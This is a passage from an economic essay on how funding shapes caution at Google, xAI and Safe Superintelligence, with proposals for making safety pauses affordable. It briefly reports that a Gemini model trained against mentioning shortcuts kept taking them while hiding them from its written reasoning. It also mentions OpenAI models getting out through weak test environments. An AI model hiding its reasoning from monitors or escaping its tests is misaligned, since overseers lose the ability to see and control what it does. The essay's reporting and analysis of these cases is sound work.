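Google's best-known rush came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than ten weeks later, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. In a promotional video, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $100 billion of market value on February 8, 2023, and its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day. Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* attributes the drop to the error and a company event that failed to impress, which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

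Bard's mistake about astronomy hurt nobody, so investors were probably punishing Google for being behind rather than for being careless. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind, its London-based AI lab, with its other main research group, Google Brain, to move faster. The fall in the share price may have contributed to the merger. But Google had rushed Bard out before the shares fell, so ChatGPT's success seems to have prompted the rush.

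Alphabet can't quite pay for all its spending from profits. By June 2026 Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. That is about 2% of Alphabet's February market value, so Google has little reason to fear running out of money. Its founders can also outvote impatient shareholders.

Google still releases models quickly, although it needs investors much less than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That count slightly overstates Google's pace, because one of the four, Hydrogen, is small, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, and another, Carbon, at first went only to selected users. But Google kept pace with Anthropic and OpenAI,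 which also released new models that autumn.

Google publishes safety tests, including some that reflect badly on it, which suggests it cares about more than its image. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have been misled.

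For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had outside experts grade the safety work of nine AI companies. The experts gave Google credit for extending its safety framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, but they could not tell which body at Google could stop a release without the executives' consent. OpenAI's foundation has that power, at least on paper. Google's wealth protects its managers from impatient investors, but it doesn't give anyone else the power to block a release.

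### SpaceX: investors who knew about Grok

SpaceX sold shares in its IPO at $135 each, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026)). Musk kept about 82% of the votes, so he can choose a majority of the board by himself, and SpaceX is exempt from some of Nasdaq's governance rules.

Little of the money from the IPO was for AI. Shortly before the sale, when SpaceX expected to raise $80 billion, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had already promised more than three-quarters of it to lenders, xAI investors and the seller of some radio spectrum. That left less than $18 billion for building AI infrastructure. SpaceX has other businesses to draw on, but the IPO extended xAI's runway by much less than it would have if all the money had gone to AI.

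In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX warned investors that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could produce nonconsensual or exploitative images through its "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which have looser limits than the standard product. Authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used SpaceX's AI products to make explicit images of others without consent and sexualised content representing children. SpaceX added that it had already lost access to some markets because of regulators.

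SpaceX also listed new AI laws as a risk, because they could force it to restrict or drop Grok's "less constrained modes". Shareholders could therefore lose money both from the harm the modes do and from a law against them. SpaceX was still offering the modes when it filed, so it evidently thought them worth the risk. The expected legal cost was small relative to its valuation at the IPO. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million, about 0.03% of that valuation, for possible losses in court, only partly because of Grok's images.

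None of this prevented SpaceX's IPO from being the largest in American history up to then. The shares traded poorly in their first weeks, but no evidence links that to Grok. Any link would be difficult to detect with an event study because SpaceX's share price also depends on rockets and satellite internet, just as Waymo's effect on Alphabet's share price is hard to separate from that of Alphabet's other businesses.

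The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence at xAI of a meaningful safety team or of a procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. They lowered xAI's grade from D to F, and the company dropped from fourth place to seventh. Their evidence ends on June 3, eight days before SpaceX priced its shares, so pressure from public shareholders can't explain the grade, though preparing for the IPO might have contributed.

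Some investors did complain about staff losses at xAI, but mainly out of concern for the lab's value. In March, after a wave of departures, Musk had written that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up." SOC Investment Group objected in a letter that SpaceX had left this remark out of its IPO filing, and suggested that SpaceX might need to test whether xAI had lost value (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

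Musk's control means that shareholders can neither speed up xAI nor slow it down. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the general vote, and Anthropic has the highest grade in the index. Founder control protects a company from its shareholders, so how the company behaves depends on what the founder wants.

Elon Musk founded both SpaceX and xAI, and comparing them shows how much an outside regulator can add. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must license SpaceX's launches. After several Starship test flights went wrong, including the twelfth, SpaceX had to investigate and satisfy the FAA that the public would be safe before flying again. No American agency has to approve a new version of xAI's Grok, even after earlier versions have caused harm. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because a failed rocket also destroys SpaceX's own property, which gives the company a strong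 reason to find the fault anyway.

### Safe Superintelligence: paid to wait

Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, founded SSI with two partners in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, under a business model that would shield both from short-term commercial pressure. In real-options terms, SSI keeps its option to launch and spends its money on making that option more valuable.

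| Date | New money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that by November 25, 2026, SSI had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper. It also reports that SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months. Some investors will therefore pay for growth value even when a company refuses to say when the growth will start.

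SSI can wait because it spends little on anything except research. Its $8 billion would cover less than two months of OpenAI's recent operating losses. When SSI had raised $3 billion, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the research gap with rivals was smaller than it looked, because they devote much of their compute to serving customers and much of their staff to product features. Patel replied that OpenAI alone was estimated to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever may have since moved closer to Patel's view. In July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership that would increase SSI's compute tenfold.

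In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested, said the first model was days away, but it had not appeared three months later. If investors did press for a launch, SSI resisted, which was easier so soon after Nvidia's $5 billion.

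Nobody has published a new valuation of SSI since April 2025, so it is unclear whether waiting has preserved its value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $1.25 trillion between the spring of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. If SSI is still worth about $32 billion, investors would have done better with a lab that sold products. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's valuation at the end of 2027 is $35 billion, though it expects any newly published figure to be much higher. Nvidia may already have paid a much higher price in July.

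Outsiders have even less evidence about whether SSI is careful. A lab that is holding back a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one whose research has failed. SSI has published no safety framework or safety research, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't rate it. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that even SSI's investors had seen little of its research by the 2025 round. Nvidia was impressed enough to invest after what it called "rare access" to SSI's work. But Nvidia was choosing an investment, not auditing safety, and Globes expects SSI to spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

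That private look does solve one problem from the signalling models, because a lab that can show its research to one large investor in confidence doesn't need an early launch to prove itself. The public learns nothing from this, so private disclosure can't replace an independent evaluator who is free to publish.

Holding back a product can also make it less safe. Patel argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found failures and corrected them. Sutskever partly agreed. He said the plan to go straight to superintelligence was now a "maybe", and that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and early. He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because the world benefits from seeing powerful AI. Neither reason is a demand from investors, although a longer wait would also require more of their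 money.

If some dangers appear only in use, a company can't learn about them without releasing something, and a small release can provide that information, as a Phase I drug trial does. In that case, a lab that releases nothing until the end makes its most dangerous decision with the least experience. Sutskever answers that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release.

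### How far the comparisons can go

| | Google | SpaceX (xAI) | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money for AI | Profits from other businesses | Share sales, debt and other businesses | Private investors |
| Releases in 2026 | Four models in the seven weeks to November 18 | Several versions of Grok | None |
| Safety grade, July 2026 | C (2.01 out of 4.3) | F (0.65) | Not rated |
| Share of staff or compute spent on safety | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

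Seven experts assessed each company on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert chose their own weights, and the grades are averages of their scores. Google's grades ranged from B- for sharing information to D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. xAI failed three of the six areas.

How the companies are funded explains almost nothing about their scores. Google, Meta and Alibaba, which all have large profitable businesses, average 1.40. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and France's Mistral, which have all relied heavily on outside investors, average 1.48. These averages leave out two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Scores within the second group range from 0.33 to 2.66, a far larger difference than the 0.08 between the two averages.

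The categories also overlap. Alphabet owns stakes in both Anthropic and SSI, and Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and SSI, so the profits of a few large companies help fund several of the labs classed as investor-funded.

The AI Safety Index measures what companies disclose better than it measures how safe their products are. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. The index's reviewers rely on public documents and a survey, which Google answered and xAI did not. SSI would probably get a failing grade even if its research were excellent. Large companies also find it easier to write the frameworks and reports that raise scores, although Meta and Alibaba show that size is not enough.

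Changes over time are more informative. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Google and Meta pay for AI mainly from their own profits, and Anthropic and OpenAI mainly from investors' money, so rivalry, which all four face, explains the retreat better than funding does. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) points out that the retreat began before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

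Release dates suggest the same explanation, but they are a crude measure. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI and Meta all released models around July 2026. Labs that watch one another would release models close together regardless of who funded them. However, OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the American government wanted time to assess it, so the government partly determined the public release date. Counting releases also treats small models and flagships as equal, and it misses models that labs use only internally.

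Safety investment is the hardest thing to compare. OpenAI's estimate of the compute it uses for monitoring is one of the few public figures, and it leaves out safety research and testing. A lab could also count the same work as safety or as product development, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

As with Waymo and Tesla, these companies differ in much besides funding. Google has many thousands of employees and a research culture older than the AI boom, SSI has about 50 people, and Musk has run xAI throughout. The index's next edition will be the first to cover xAI under a listed owner, which would allow a before-and-after comparison. But xAI's staff and structure have changed so much in the same year that any shift in its grade would still be hard to attribute to shareholders.

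## Proposals to make caution affordable

The four big developers that weakened their promises to pause unilaterally would probably find such promises easier to make if pausing cost them less. Under the waiting rule from the real options section, a delay benefits shareholders if the reduction in the chance of a company-ending accident (Δp) exceeds the sum of the value lost to rivals (ℓ), the added risk that funding fails (f) and the cash cost (c/W). The proposals differ in which of these terms they change.

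### Paying for a pause in advance

Sharma wants boards to put in writing, before any launch, who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record their reasons before the release, so a chief executive could not launch first and explain later. A board committee would hear of every breach, and managers who bypassed a safeguard would face consequences.

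These measures change who judges Δp, but they don't make a delay cheaper. Who judges it matters when the people judging the danger also gain most from the launch. TuSimple's security teams, for example, learned about its drive with no one in the cab only after it had happened. A written trigger for a pause can work, as OpenAI's August pause showed, but only while the company leaves it in place.

Sharma's 90-day delay is a stress test, not a recommended length, and it can be run with Anthropic's figures. The company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, and about $220 billion in cash after its IPO. The test could assume that Anthropic held back a model for 90 days, that its costs stayed the same, and that sales would otherwise have grown by another 47%.

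| Sales during the delay | Revenue lost | Share of cash | Share of $1.75 trillion valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow half as fast | $4 billion | 2% | 0.2% |
| Stay flat | $8 billion | 4% | 0.5% |
| Fall by a quarter | $12 billion | 5% | 0.7% |
| Stop completely | $25 billion | 11% | 1.4% |

Anthropic could cover any of these losses, and the estimates are probably too high because growth was already slowing. Shareholders would lose more from the delay. If all future profits arrived 90 days late, the valuation should fall by about 2.3%, or $41 billion, at a 10% required return. This sum overlaps with the lost revenue, so the two can't be added. A cash reserve reduces neither this loss nor ℓ.

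A reserve does more for a lab that loses money, because it lowers f. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter, so a 90-day reserve would have taken nearly all of the $15 billion it had raised by mid-November in its latest round, though it could still have drawn on the money from March. Boyle and Guthrie's model implies that the time to build such a reserve is while investors are generous.

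### One rule for every lab

If all labs wait, none loses customers to the others, so ℓ falls to almost zero. In the earlier example with strong rivals, a rule that bound every lab would cut the cost of the delay from 4% of the valuation to 1%, and waiting would become worthwhile.

In July 2026, staff at the leading labs asked the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", said that "intense competitive pressure" stops any lab from slowing alone. More than 1,200 had signed by the time Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Many signatories presumably signed despite owning shares in their employers, though a common slowdown would cost them less than one by their employer alone.

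Amodei's November plan would write a common slowdown into American law, but only for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out its five parts.

| Rule | What it would require | Effect on the waiting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | A better estimate of Δp |
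| Testing and audits | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and training runs | Someone outside the company decides |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, modelled on bank supervisors | A better estimate of Δp, and proof that a delay is about safety |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Lower ℓ |
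| Capability thresholds | No training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up | Lower ℓ and higher Δp |

Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links the gap to investors' pressure to keep up in the race. But rivalry would produce the same gap without any investors, since a lab incurs ℓ when it waits alone but not when every lab waits.

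The difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait grows with each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and thinks development should stop altogether. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the danger point. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be shorter, because labs could keep using their older models for research during each wait.

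The rules' effect also depends on their thresholds. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). None of the crashes or deaths described in earlier sections came close to that threshold. Such a law would leave smaller harms to the courts and the states. Amodei wants states to stay free to go further in most areas, Lotz reports, whereas Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies.

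### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, used the term for Amodei's plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). People outside the administration share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

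Parts of the plan favor the leading labs, and parts favor their competitors. It exempts companies far from the frontier, which would include most start-ups. A wait before using the strongest model for research would also set back the lab that has that model the most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. But embedded evaluators and licensed tests would burden a lab like Safe Superintelligence, with about 50 staff, more than one with thousands.

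Regulatory capture might even make labs more careful. Rules that kept out new rivals would lower ℓ for the labs already at the frontier, much as protection from competition seems to have kept American banks careful. The plan could therefore reduce the danger even if Sacks is right about the motive, though customers would face higher prices and less choice.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Gan notes, however, that under Justice Department guidance, joint research ventures and standard-setting are judged case by case on their benefits and harms. An agreement on safety standards is therefore easier to defend than one on prices or output, and an agreement to delay better products falls somewhere in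 between. If Congress imposed the delay, the labs would not need to agree among themselves.

### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

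- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

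The four layers could raise Δp by making safety work better, but they would not change ℓ. Gan's model suggests that if every lab had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because labs would raise their research on capabilities from 50% of compute to 75%. When safety work is better, each month of delay prevents less danger, so a lab has less reason to wait. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

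Gan probably overstates this reaction. In the 25% case, the labs would have no compute left for customers, which can happen in the model only because it ignores sales during the race. Gan also doesn't model how audits work, and a good auditor might have spotted the weak test environments that let OpenAI's models out in July. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find, so investors and customers may never see the findings.

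### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety rule can also make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a lab that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

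Suppose two companies contribute to a product that earns 4 for each unit of safety. They split the earnings equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Each company then maximizes its own profit by adding one unit, which gives the product a safety of 2 and each company a profit of 3.

If a regulator requires a safety level of at least 1.8 from the specialist only, the product becomes less safe, even though it already exceeded that level. The lab can now add nothing, since the law forces the specialist to reach 1.8 alone. The lab's profit rises to 3.6 and the specialist's falls to 0.36. If the regulator instead requires 1.2 from the lab and 2.4 from the finished product, each company adds 1.2 and makes 3.36. The product is safer and both companies earn more than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

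In the full model, the companies bargain over the split after they learn the rule, and the rule still backfires in a wide range of settings. This result depends on customers noticing safety and paying for it. Where they do, it is a reason not to regulate only the hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI, an approach that is tempting because each already has a regulator.

### Making accidents dearer and winning less valuable

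Sacks wants product liability and market pressure to discipline the labs, rather than a requirement for approval before release. The European Union is also extending liability. From December 9, 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

Liability gives shareholders a reason to care about accidents that the company would survive. Suppose a 90-day delay costs Anthropic $8 billion, as in the flat-sales case. A potential $100 billion court award justifies the delay only if the delay cuts the chance of the accident by at least 8 percentage points. For a $500 billion award, 1.6 points would be enough. Because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, liability is much better suited to harms like those in the Cruise and Sarepta cases than to the catastrophes that the labs'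 own staff fear.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to assess the danger, and a lab that tested longer could earn a lower premium. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base their prices, and Anthropic already warns that its losses could exceed its cover. A flat premium would repeat the mistake of deposit insurance, which charged careful and reckless banks the same rate. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and also contribute to a shared fund if one operator's accident exceeds its cover. A similar fund for AI would give each lab a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear scheme caps what the industry pays, so the public bears losses above the cap.

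Sharing the winnings lowers ℓ, since a lab that comes second loses less. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was an early version of this, and OpenAI dropped it in the restructuring that SoftBank wanted, which suggests that investors dislike the idea. A government could also share the winnings through a tax, but the effect would depend on which profits it taxed. In Gan's model, taxing all of the labs' profits at one rate would change nothing, because the prize would stay the same share of the labs' total value. A two-thirds tax on only the winner's extra profit would cut the prize from half of the labs' total value to a quarter of their after-tax value.

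Open publication removes any competitive advantage from speed. Gan imagines every lab publishing its capability findings at once, so that all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also speeds up and endangers everyone equally, so each lab weighs the whole danger against the whole gain, as someone setting a common rule for all labs would.

| Change in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
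|---|---|
| Race as it is | 75% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety | 54% |
| Two-thirds tax on the winner's extra profit | 49% |
| Common pace, with a delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common pace, with no limit on the delay | 6% |
| Every capability finding published at once | 6% |

The proposal in the last row is the least realistic. Labs would publish late or keep some research private, which would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, a problem Gan leaves out along with the misuse of published models. Investors would have little reason to fund the research, because most of the growth value they pay for comes from the hope that a lab will take the lead. Publishing only safety findings is much easier, but it would not change the race.

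### What investors can ask for

Investors could also press for caution themselves, through votes, conditions on their funding and rules about what they buy. Votes have little power at Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet, where the founders can outvote all other shareholders.

Investors have more power before they pay, as SoftBank showed when it made funding for OpenAI conditional on the company's restructuring. An investor could similarly hold back part of its money until an outside evaluator has approved a model. But a lab can turn to someone less demanding, as Uber did after its fatal crash, so investors who require caution must compete with others who don't.

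OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 is the next good opportunity. Banks that sell a company's shares can be sued if the prospectus misleads buyers, so they have reason to ask who can stop a release and whether anyone has tested that power. Companies that buy AI also have leverage. Sharma suggests they negotiate for notice when a lab weakens a promised protection and, where possible, the right to end the contract.

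Index rules are a less precise tool. Funds that track a share index have to buy the shares in it, so an index provider could require companies to have an independent safety committee before they join. From 2017 to 2023, S&P barred companies with several classes of shares from joining the S&P 500, but founders kept listing such companies, and S&P dropped the rule.

### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

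Some opponents think there is little danger to reduce. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). If he is right, Δp is close to zero and cutting the cost of waiting would not make a delay worthwhile. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, though OpenAI's leaders argued the same week that labs should prove their safeguards before building more capable systems.

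Others accept the danger but point to the harm a delay would do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, slowing down will lead to deaths they would have prevented. The harm may be smaller than it looks, because existing models would stay in use and new drugs would still need years of trials. A catastrophe would delay the cures for much longer than a slowdown would.

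A common slowdown could also hurt savers. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI. Even if a common rule lowered ℓ, it might raise f at every lab by making investors doubt the whole industry. The direct effect of a delay seems bearable, though. If Anthropic's growth arrived a year late, its $1.67 trillion of growth value should fall by about 9%, or $150 billion, which is less than the value its shares lost between the open and the close on their first day of trading.

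Competition from China is the hardest objection to answer. Amodei says in Ortutay's report that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Waits of 60 to 90 days over six generations could add up to more than that, so a purely American rule might use up the whole lead, though a 14-day wait would not. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. A treaty that did would need inspectors inside data centres, and both sides would worry about what the inspectors learned.

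How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on where Chinese progress comes from. If Chinese labs learn mostly by studying American models, they would slow down too, and the gap might hardly change. If they advance mostly through their own research, a unilateral American rule would give them the lead within a few model generations, and Tan's model, in which a rival launches regardless of what its competitor does, would start to describe the race quite well.
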